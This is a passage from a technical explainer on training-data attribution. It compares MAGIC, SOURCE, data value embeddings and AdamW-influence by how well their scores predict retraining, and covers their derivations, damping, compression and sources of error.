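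A much simpler score, which multiplies each block's gradient by the query's gradient at the window's starting checkpoint, did badly on the same kind of test. Its LDS was between $-0.08$ and 0.21 in six windows, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models. The simple scores still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, so a reader who inspected only the top of the list could easily have trusted them.

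The 86M windows show how quickly accuracy can disappear:

| Updates in the window | Blocks per update | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

(The length of the 64-block window assumes the same total data as the 512-block and 128-block windows.)

The batch size varied along with the number of updates in much of this grid, and Lee and colleagues name neither as the main cause. They did not run the 86M window with 100 updates of 512 blocks, which would have helped separate the two. But the scores follow the number of updates more closely than the batch size, so the number of updates is the likelier cause. This also fits Deng and colleagues' finding that errors grow with the number of remaining updates. Most of the windows used only one seed, so the exact point where accuracy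 collapses is uncertain.

Overflow can't explain the failure at 400 updates, because at the full run's growth rate the gradient would be only five to seven times as large by then. The predictions seem to go wrong long before the gradient overflows, which is why preventing overflow did not fix the full run.

Unlike a full-run score, a window score gives no information about the data before the checkpoint or about how much of an effect survives later training. The 152M windows were also not stretches of the original run, since they used batches of 512 and a constant learning rate, whereas the original run used batches of 64 and a decaying rate. Over any one window, the model went at most from solving 1 test problem to solving 8, so the scores explain a small fall in loss rather than how the model acquired the skill.

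### Why MAGIC did better in its original tests

Ilyas and Engstrom reported an LDS of 0.96 or higher in three settings, while Lee and colleagues got close to zero in some of theirs. Both deleted 1% of the data and fixed the seed. The gap probably comes mainly from differences in the length, starting point and smoothness of the runs. Model size probably doesn't explain it, since the GPT-2 model in MAGIC's original tests had 125 million parameters, between the sizes of Lee and colleagues' two models.

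MAGIC's original language-model tests were short fine-tuning runs that started from pretrained models, much as the workaround starts from a briefly trained model. Quirke and colleagues' repeat of the GPT-2 test used only 288 updates, about 1% as many as the full 86M run.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain by run length or starting point. ResNet-9 trained for 600 updates from random parameters and still scored 0.96, while the 86M language model scored $-0.08$ over 400 updates from a checkpoint. Smoothness could explain the difference. The ResNet-9 recipe included large batches, a wide network, outputs multiplied by 0.04 and a smooth replacement for max pooling. Lee and colleagues tried a narrower set of changes, mainly to damping, clipping and the optimizer. But images and text differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied run length, starting point and smoothness one at a time.

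The two sets of results are therefore compatible. MAGIC computes the correct derivative in both, but how well that derivative predicts retraining depends on the run. No one has yet shown that it predicts retraining well over a full pretraining run, and a high score on a fine-tuning task is weak evidence that it would.

### What carries over to another run

Even accurate window scores applied only to their own run. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used the same blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between the windows' block scores ranged from $-0.01$ to 0.09. Between seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

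This makes the scores a poor basis for choosing individual blocks for the next run, but it doesn't make them wrong, because MAGIC attributes a single model. Averaging over seeds would help only slowly. If scores from two seeds correlate at 0.08, a standard formula for the reliability of averages implies that it would take about 50 runs for the average score to correlate at 0.9 with the true average.

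Patterns across whole data families did recur. Lee and colleagues took the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and divided each family's share of each group by its share of the window. Chance would give a ratio of 1. The table shows these ratios for the 152M window in which the skill first appeared, and the results of a separate deletion experiment.

| Family | Ratio, most helpful 5% | Ratio, most harmful 5% | Test problems solved after deletion |
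|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts are overrepresented both among the blocks that lower the loss most and among those that raise it most, so a high ratio does not show that a family helps overall. The ratios also changed between windows as the model learned.

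Lee and colleagues tested whether a family helps by deleting it. They returned to the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds per family. The model solved no problems without worked examples. Without primitive facts, it solved 22 fewer problems than when random blocks were removed. The drops from removing code traces or verbal procedures were small enough to be chance.

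Ranking the four arithmetic families by the effect of deleting them gives the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two random rankings of four items would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. It also doesn't validate the scores themselves, because the windows passed tests with 1% deletions over 100 updates, and deleting a whole family for eight epochs is a far larger change. A similar experiment on the 86M model gave the same order, but only the effect of worked examples was statistically significant.

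The deletions also changed the proportion of arithmetic in the data, which was 50% after random removal, 43% after removing an arithmetic family and 57% after removing web blocks. The gain of 15 problems after removing web blocks may simply reflect more practice at arithmetic, and part of the loss after removing primitive facts may reflect less practice. Worked examples also share the test's format, so without them the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format as well as the ability to calculate.

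## Approximating the run by a few segments

Computing the exact derivative requires every state of the training run, stored or recomputed, and over a long run the derivative can grow too large to be useful. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into a few segments and uses a simple formula for how each segment affects a small change in the parameters.

### From single updates to averages

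In the unrolled formula, each use of an example displaces the parameters, and every later update multiplies that displacement by a bracket $I-\eta_t H_t$. To estimate the effect of removing example $z_j$ altogether, we add up its uses. Bae and colleagues consider the result for any one run too noisy, so they average over the random choice of mini-batches while keeping the starting parameters fixed:

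$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'_T-\theta_T]\approx\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\frac{\eta_t\,m_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_t)\Big].$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of times $z_j$ appears in mini-batch $B_t$. Its average is $|B_t|/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so on average each update contributes the example's gradient times $\eta_t/n$.

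This average still takes a lot of computation, so Bae and colleagues cut the run into segments. Within a segment, they treat the learning rate, the average Hessian and each example's average gradient as constant. They also treat different updates, and different segments, as statistically independent, so the average of a long product becomes a product of averages.

Now take one direction with curvature $s$, in a segment of $K$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, and let $c=\eta K$. Each update multiplies a displacement by $1-\eta s$, so the fraction that survives the whole segment is

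$$(1-\eta s)^K\approx e^{-cs}.$$

The example also adds new displacements during the segment. The one from the last update is still at full size when the segment ends, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of $1-\eta s$, and so on. These form a geometric series, and for a gradient of size 1 the total is

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta s)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta s)^K}{s}\approx\frac{1-e^{-cs}}{s}.$$

The classical influence function has $1/s$ in place of this expression. The table compares the two for $c=10$, which could be 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The "damped" column is explained below.

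| Curvature $s$ | Fraction that survives | Contribution | Classical $1/s$ | Damped $1/(s+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | infinite | 10 |

At $s=1$, the contribution is about 1, as in the classical formula, because 100 updates are enough for the parameters to settle in that direction. At $s=0.01$, they have hardly begun to settle. The classical formula gives 100, the distance they would move if training went on forever. The contribution here is 9.5, just under the limit of 10 that a constant pull of 1 could move them in 100 updates of size 0.1.

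To get the full formula, we apply both functions to the average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ of each segment $\ell$. This means splitting a vector into components along the eigenvectors of $\bar H_\ell$ and multiplying each component by the function's value at its eigenvalue. Let $S_\ell$ be the matrix that does this with $e^{-cs}$ and $R_\ell$ the one that does it with $(1-e^{-cs})/s$. If $\bar g_\ell$ is the example's average gradient in segment $\ell$, the predicted effect of removing it is

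$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,R_\ell\,\bar g_\ell .$$

Each segment adds a contribution, which later segments reduce. A segment can also be a whole stage of training with its own dataset.

The three-update example shows the effect of the averaging. Skipping target 4 changed the final parameter by $-0.5$ with the order 4, 0, 2 and by $-1.75$ with the order 2, 0, 4. The average effect over all six possible orders is $-1$. If we treat each run as one segment, the average gradient of target 4 is $-3$ in the first run and $-3.5$ in the second, and SOURCE gives $-0.78$ and $-0.91$. Both estimates are closer to the average effect than the classical estimate of $-0.67$ is, but neither is a good estimate for its own run. Much of the remaining difference from the average comes from the exponential, which is a rough approximation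 at a learning rate of 0.5. With the exact geometric series, the estimates are $-0.88$ and $-1.02$.

### A reason for damping

Damping an influence function turns $1/s$ into $1/(s+\lambda)$. People normally choose the constant $\lambda$ by trial and error.

SOURCE gives a value directly. The contribution $(1-e^{-cs})/s$ is close to $1/s$ when $s$ is large and to $c$ when $s$ is near zero. The damped inverse has the same two limits if we set

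$$\lambda=\frac1c=\frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

In between, it is at most 23% too small. A damped influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, except that it uses the gradients and curvature of the final model instead of averages over the run. In this view, damping represents the limited time training had to move the parameters along flat directions, so a longer run needs less damping.

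The implied damping can vary a lot between runs. Bae and colleagues trained a small network on about 6,000 images from FashionMNIST for 20 epochs. Their optimizer used momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective learning rate ten times the nominal 0.03. With roughly 1,900 updates, $c$ is about 560 and the implied damping is about 0.002. They also trained a version for only three epochs with a nominal learning rate of 0.01. Its implied damping is about 0.036, or 20 times as large.

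### Running SOURCE from six checkpoints

In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints and grouped them into three equal segments, for early, middle and late training. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For each segment, average the curvature over its two checkpoints, and compute $c$ from the average learning rate and the number of updates.
2. Take the gradient of the query at the final parameters.
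3. Starting with the last segment, multiply this vector by $R_\ell$ and take its product with each training example's average gradient in the segment. Add the result to the example's score.
4. Multiply the vector from before step 3 by $S_\ell$ and go back one segment.

Both functions depend on the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix, which is far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores curvature between different layers. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two matrices with a million entries each can replace the full one. It then combines the eigenvectors of these two matrices into directions for the whole layer and measures the curvature along each direction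 from the data.

Using EK-FAC causes SOURCE to miss some effects. Bae and colleagues computed scores only from the main weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and normalization layers. The Gauss-Newton matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, so for a model trained with SGD, no segment in SOURCE can enlarge a displacement. SOURCE would give finite scores for Lee and colleagues' arithmetic run, where the exact gradient overflowed, but it would miss any real amplification.

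For Adam, SOURCE treats the scaling of each parameter's step as constant within a segment. The exponential is hard to apply to the rescaled curvature with EK-FAC, so Bae and colleagues apply it using only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. This treatment of Adam is much simpler than MAGIC's.

With the six checkpoints used here, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that also use EK-FAC, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, then computes gradients and curvature once per segment, which reduces the factor to three. Neither factor depends on the number of updates. SOURCE needs the checkpoints, the learning rates and, for Adam, the step scaling, so it cannot be used on a model whose developer released only the final parameters.

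### How well the scores predict retraining

Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other methods by their LDS on random halves of the training data. These are the results on FashionMNIST, with scores from one trained model and averaged over ten:

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
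| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HyDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SOURCE did about as well with one trained model as influence functions did with ten. HyDRA, which leaves out the curvature, scored only about a third as high as SOURCE. Bae and colleagues also trained 512 models on random halves of the data and scored each example by the difference between models trained with and without it, but these scores had an LDS of only 0.11.

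They ran similar tests on two regression datasets, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, three text-classification tasks with BERT, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With scores from a single model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task.

The comparison with influence functions is less clear because their damping was $10^{-8}$, more than 100,000 times smaller than the value SOURCE implies for FashionMNIST. Some of SOURCE's advantage may therefore come from suitable damping rather than from following the run.

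Stopping training early should favour SOURCE, because the classical influence-function formula assumes convergence. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST and 30% of the target values in a dataset on concrete strength, then trained for only three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on the fully trained models. SOURCE did best, and its scores from one model usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

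A test on linear models isolates the effect of early stopping more cleanly because their loss is convex. After three epochs of linear or logistic regression, SOURCE with one segment had a higher LDS than influence functions, and the gap narrowed with more training. When Bae and colleagues solved for the exact optimum, influence functions predicted the retrained models well, even when only one example was removed. The gap at three epochs therefore comes largely from stopping before the optimum.

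SOURCE also did best at finding training examples whose removal flipped predictions on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, a text task called RTE, and a two-stage task with rotated digits. The examples it finds can be easy to interpret. In RTE, the model decides whether a passage implies a sentence. One test passage implies "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics", and the most harmful training example for it paired the same sentence with a passage that does not imply it.

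### The exception on CIFAR-10

With scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. EK-FAC is a likely reason for the exception. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, it also has to assume that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Averaging over models reduces the noise from individual runs, but it can't remove an error that all the models' curvature estimates share.

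Wang and colleagues provided evidence for this explanation in 2025 with ASTRA, a method that starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it step by step. To compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$ for a Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and a query gradient $q$, the basic iteration is

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha(G+\lambda I)v+\alpha q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. It uses curvature from random batches of data and makes none of EK-FAC's assumptions. However, it can take thousands of steps, because it is very slow along flat directions. Stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, by the same calculation that gives SOURCE's damping of $1/(\eta K)$.

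ASTRA multiplies each step by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix, which enlarges the steps along flat directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. To use ASTRA in SOURCE, Wang and colleagues replaced $R_\ell$ with the damped inverse, since the iteration can compute an inverse but not an exponential. They kept EK-FAC for $S_\ell$ because they found no evidence that improving it raised the LDS.

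ASTRA's more accurate inverse raised SOURCE's LDS in most settings, as it did for influence functions, and the gain was especially large for ResNet-9. Averaging over models also helped more with ASTRA than with EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues gave influence functions the damping value implied by SOURCE, so the gain over EK-FAC doesn't come from a difference in damping. ASTRA needs up to a few hundred iterations per segment for each query, so handling many queries takes a lot of computation.

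In another experiment, removing the flattest directions from influence estimates on MNIST and FashionMNIST lowered the LDS considerably. The classical $1/s$ weighting and SOURCE's differ most in these directions, so the choice between them matters there.

### When more segments help

Adding segments changes the score only if the average gradient or average curvature changes during the run. If both stay the same, three segments with $c=10$ each give exactly the same score as one segment with $c=30$.

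Suppose an example's gradient has size 3 in the first of three segments and then drops to 0 because the network has learned the example. In a direction with curvature 1, later training erases almost all of the example's early effect, so the three-segment formula gives a score of almost zero. A single segment averages the gradient to 1 over the whole run and gives a score of 1. In a direction with curvature 0.01, later training erases little, so three segments give 23 and a single segment gives a similar score of 26. More segments therefore help most when an example's gradient changes a lot and later training can overwrite its effect.

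In tests by Bae and colleagues, one segment was often enough for good results, but three typically gave a higher LDS. They divided their runs into equal thirds and suggest that future versions could place the boundaries where the gradients or curvature change. They warn that both can change drastically during pretraining of a large transformer, so such a run may need many more segments, and therefore more checkpoints.

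Two checkpoints per segment may seem too few to estimate an average. The faster version of SOURCE, which averages the parameters first, generally had a somewhat lower LDS in the original tests. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between averaging the parameters and averaging over a few checkpoints, but they compared the two in only a few settings.

The assumption that updates are independent is harder to check, and adding segments does not remove the error it causes. Suppose half of all runs pass through a flat region where each update keeps 90% of a displacement, while the other half pass through a sharper region where each update keeps 70%. After 20 updates, the average displacement left is about 6% of the original. SOURCE would average the curvature first, assume each update keeps 80%, and get about 1%. Bae and colleagues acknowledge neglecting such correlations, but their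 experiments don't measure the resulting error separately.

Even with many segments, SOURCE does not use the exact step at which an example appeared. Two identical examples in the same segment get the same score, even if training used one at the start of the segment and the other at the end. This is reasonable when the target is an average over data orders, but it makes SOURCE a poor choice for explaining one particular run.

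### A retest on larger language models

In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE did better than EK-FAC influence functions but far worse than MAGIC. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same library, Bergson, to test all three methods on GPT-2 and on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about 12 times as large. They trained each model on 512 short blocks of Wikipedia text, in one pass of 16 AdamW updates. For SOURCE, they divided the run into four segments of four updates, with two checkpoints in each. They removed 50 blocks, one at a time, and compared each method's scores with the changes in loss on 64 other blocks.

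| Method | GPT-2, rank correlation | GPT-2, time | Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank correlation | Qwen2.5-1.5B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 21 minutes | Out of GPU memory | – |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 14 minutes | 0.28 | 7.8 hours |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.68 | 3 minutes | 0.43 | 76 minutes |

The GPT-2 result is good considering that SOURCE predicts an average over data orders, while the test removes a single use from one fixed run. SOURCE saves little over MAGIC here because the run was so short. It used half as many checkpoints as updates (eight for 16), whereas six checkpoints for 10,000 updates would be a tiny fraction.

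On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE took six times as long as influence functions and gave worse scores. The reason is unclear, but SOURCE's simplified treatment of Adam may contribute. After 16 updates, Adam's running averages are still based on very few batches, so they can change quickly even within a short segment. Deng and colleagues also found, on a small MNIST network, that treating AdamW as SGD accounts for a larger share of the error when the learning rate is low or few updates remain. But SOURCE did well on GPT-2, which had the same training schedule. Liu and colleagues used one seed per model, so the result may not hold for other runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

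They also tried OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. SOURCE could not run within their limit of one terabyte of disk space.

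## Scoring each use of an example from one recorded run

Wang and colleagues, who named trajectory-specific leave-one-out, give every use of a training example its own vector, called a data value embedding, which estimates how that use moved the final parameters. This distinguishes two identical examples in the same segment, which SOURCE can't do. The vectors don't depend on the query, so once a developer has recorded the gradients from a run and computed the vectors, a new query takes only a dot product with each of them, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query.

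### One vector per use

In the unrolled formula, the query's gradient multiplies a series of brackets and the example's gradient. The data value embedding is everything in that formula except the query's gradient. If $g_s(z)=\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$ is the gradient of example $z$ at update $s$, the embedding is

$$e_s(z)=(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,g_s(z),$$

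and dropping that use changes the query by about $\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}e_s(z)$. For an example that appears in several epochs, the embeddings of its uses are added together.

Computing each embedding separately would take a Hessian-vector product per example for every later update, as in the exact version of HyDRA. Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the curvature out of the examples' own gradients:

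$$H_t\approx\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}g_t(z)\,g_t(z)^{\top}.$$

The algorithm then needs no Hessian-vector products. It keeps a matrix $M$, which starts at zero, and goes through the updates from last to first:

1. For each example in $B_s$, compute $e_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\big(g_s(z)-M g_s(z)\big)$.
2. Add $\sum_{z\in B_s}e_s(z)\,g_s(z)^{\top}$ to $M$ and go back one update.

The matrix $M$ describes how much of a displacement later training removes. Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per update. The last example has gradient $(2,0)$, so its embedding is $(0.2,0)$. The example before it has gradient $(1,1)$, and the dot product of the two gradients is 2. Its embedding is $0.1\times[(1,1)-2\times(0.2,0)]=(0.06,0.1)$. The later example removes 40% of the earlier one's effect on the first parameter and none of its effect on the second.

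An early example thus loses influence when later examples have similar gradients. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing. The text keeps more of its influence if only a few similar texts follow than if many do, because the later texts teach the model much the same things.

### When gradients are a good substitute for the Hessian

The substitution is meant for cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. It drops a term that contains the second derivative of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the probability is nearly linear in the parameters near their current values.

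A model with one parameter shows when the result is reliable. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ be its probability for "yes". The curvature of the loss is $p(1-p)$ whichever answer is correct, which is 0.09 at $p=0.9$. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". If "yes" is correct nine times out of ten, the squared gradients average 0.09, which equals the curvature. But if the model has memorized its training data and the more probable answer under the model is always correct, they average 0.01. The algorithm would then underestimate the curvature by a factor of nine and overstate how much of an early effect survives. This is probably a bigger problem after many epochs on a small dataset than in a single pass through a large one.

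### Making the vectors small enough to store

Without compression, each embedding would be as large as the model, and $M$ would have about $1.7\times10^{17}$ entries for a model with 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues reduce the size of both in several ways.

In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, two vectors that training computes anyway. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, storing the two vectors takes 2,000 numbers instead of the million in the full gradient. The saving is smaller for text, because every position in a passage has its own pair of vectors.

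The algorithm then multiplies both vectors by fixed random matrices, which shrink them while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. In the language-model experiments, each shrunken vector had 1,024 numbers per layer. The algorithm also uses a separate $M$ for each layer. This leaves out interactions between layers but reduces each matrix to about a million entries.

For Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of a text collection called the Pile, the stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes. The backward pass processed 668 examples per second on one GPU. LoGra, an efficient version of the classical influence function, processed 42 per second because it recomputes every training gradient at the final parameters. The comparison excludes the work of saving gradients during training, which Wang and colleagues say can happen in the background without slowing training.

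Compression also introduces error. A test on GPT-2 compared scores from smaller projections with scores from a projection to 4,096 numbers per layer. The embeddings' rankings were more stable than LoGra's. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, because computing the scores without projection was infeasible.

If nobody saved the gradients, treating the run as if it made a single update between consecutive checkpoints still gives approximate embeddings. When the gradients are available, several stretches of the run can be processed in parallel and the results combined. This parallel method also gives embeddings for intermediate checkpoints, which Wang and colleagues used to study how influence changes over time.

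### How well the embeddings match retraining

The direct tests used small networks trained with plain SGD on a tenth of MNIST. Wang and colleagues chose 100 training images at random and retrained without each one in turn, keeping the batch order fixed. In one test they removed the image only from the last epoch, and in the other from every epoch.

For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.82 for removal from the last epoch and 0.68 for removal from all epochs. Correlations were also high in both tests for a multilayer perceptron, while classical influence scores had almost no correlation with the true effects.

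These results are good, but removing an image from the last epoch is an easy case because few updates follow. The perceptron test also used full gradients, so it doesn't check the random projections that large models require. And SGD is the optimizer the formula was derived for, whereas the Pythia run used AdamW.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that SGD is an effective stand-in for Adam in practice, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained ResNet-18 with Adam on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled, and then retrained on the highest-scoring images. Retraining on 20% of the images gave 39% test accuracy when the embeddings were used to choose them, 35% when they were chosen at random, and 32% when they were chosen by classical influence scores. However, scores can be useful for choosing data even if they are poor estimates of the effect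 of removing each example.

### Why SGD formulas go wrong under Adam

Adam rescales each parameter's step, so a parameter with gradients around 0.001 moves about as far as one with gradients around 1. An SGD formula would give the first parameter almost no weight.

A partial fix is to divide each example's gradient by the square root of Adam's average squared gradient before scoring it. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes two earlier methods that use this average. One is TrackStar, whose paper found that uncorrected scores favoured long examples with large gradients over influential ones. But rescaling treats Adam's state as fixed. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) points out that Adam keeps updating its averages and uses past gradients, so no fixed rescaling can reproduce the whole trajectory.

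*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch for single updates. It credits each example with its average contribution over the possible subsets of a batch. Scores from an SGD run had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores from an Adam run, but that figure exaggerates the error in the formula because the two runs also passed through different parameters. Within one Adam run, the correlation with measured effects was 0.84 for SGD-based scores and above 0.99 for scores adapted to Adam. These are effects on the next parameters only, but an example can continue to affect an Adam run through Adam's running averages.

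### Carrying the change through both running averages

Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to include these later effects. It estimates the same quantity as a data value embedding but follows AdamW's updates instead of SGD's.

For SGD, removing an example from a batch is the same as shifting the parameters right after the update. For AdamW it isn't, because the removal also changes both running averages. Deng and colleagues therefore make the change in the gradient and let it spread from there. Let $g_t$ be the average gradient of mini-batch $B_t$, let $d_t$ be the displacement of the parameters as before, and let dots mark the corresponding changes in the other quantities. At update $s$, removing $z$ changes the gradient by

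$$\dot g_s=-\frac{1}{|B_s|}\,g_s(z).$$

At later updates, the gradient changes only because the parameters have moved, so $\dot g_t=H_t d_t$. Leaving out weight decay, the correction for the first steps and the small constant in the denominator, each update then gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot m_{t+1}&=\beta_1\dot m_t+(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t,\\
\dot v_{t+1}&=\beta_2\dot v_t+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t,\\
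d_{t+1}&=d_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}}-\frac{m_{t+1}\,\dot v_{t+1}}{2\,v_{t+1}^{3/2}}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

The changes $d$, $\dot m$ and $\dot v$ all start at zero, and the operations apply to each parameter separately.

The results can differ greatly from those for SGD. Suppose that a parameter's gradient is 1 at every update, whatever the parameter's value. Both of Adam's running averages are then 1, and each step equals the learning rate. Suppose also that one example contributes 0.5 of the gradient in one update. The SGD formula predicts that removing the example would reduce the parameter's movement by half a step. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ doesn't change this prediction, because $\sqrt v$ is 1.

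With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, the answer is different. Removing the example lowers $m$ by 0.05, which shortens the step by 5%. To first order, it also lowers $v$ by 0.05, which lengthens the step by 2.5%. The change in $v$ fades more slowly, so from the thirteenth update after this one, the steps are slightly longer than in the original run. These longer steps eventually offset the earlier shorter ones, so the first-order effect on the parameter is zero.

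Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, showed such delays in simulated training on quadratic losses by changing one part of the optimizer state at a time. A change to the parameters had its largest effect about 6 updates later, a change to $m$ about 16 later, and a change to $v$ about 26 later.

AdamW-influence also runs backwards and substitutes gradients for the Hessian. Its $M$ has to track the parameters and both averages, so it is three times as wide, and the method needs about three times as much memory and computation. Random projections don't work here because they mix parameters that Adam scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead restrict the calculation to a random subset of the parameters. For language models, where each subset is a tiny share of the parameters, they average the scores from ten subsets.

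### What matching the optimizer gains

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas' predictions with the true effects of dropping single uses of an example from AdamW runs. The SGD column shows results for essentially the method of Wang and colleagues. All figures are rank correlations.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
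| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
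| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula did better in every row and roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. The advantage comes from matching the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the perceptron with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula's correlation was 0.707 and the AdamW formula's was 0.047.

The runs were short. GPT-2 trained on 512 blocks of text for three epochs, or 48 updates. Llama trained on 512 examples for 64 updates. Its learning rate was set to warm up over 100 updates, so it never reached the values in the table. For each language model, the true effects cover only 50 training examples, although each correlation is an average over many queries and several runs.

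Even the corrected scores are weak at high learning rates. The AdamW formula's two lowest correlations in the table are for the MNIST networks at $10^{-3}$, a common learning rate for Adam on small networks. At $10^{-2}$, the correlations for both networks were below 0.05. A developer would learn very little from such scores about which uses mattered, even with the right optimizer in the formula.

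### Where the remaining error comes from

Deng and colleagues divide the error in attribution scores by its source:

- **Configuration error** occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The wrong optimizer is the main example, but a wrong learning-rate schedule or batch order would have the same effect.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations in the calculation, such as assuming that effects are linear.
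- **System error** comes from rounding and from GPU operations that don't give exactly the same result each time. It affects the retrained models too, so a better attribution method can't remove it.

Once the optimizer matches, the learning rate and the number of remaining updates largely determine how much error is left. Each update adds an error because the formula treats a curved response as a straight line. A higher learning rate makes that error larger, and a longer run accumulates more of these errors.

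On GPT-2, doubling the training data from 512 to 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens reduced the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. For this reason, Deng and colleagues look only a few updates ahead when they use the scores to select data during training.

Liu and Li also found that linear predictions work well over short stretches of training. They replaced the gradient of one mini-batch and followed the loss for 12 updates in two CIFAR-10 networks. The median normalized error of their prediction was about 0.04 for a sixteenth of the change. For a quarter of the change, it was 0.11 in one network and 0.15 in the other. With the full change, the linear model still ranked the largest effects on the loss with correlations of 0.89 and 0.76. Ranking by the exact effect after one update gave only 0.55 and 0.57, so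 following the optimizer state improved the ranking even over 12 updates. On Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the linear model's correlations were 0.71 to 0.83 over eight updates.

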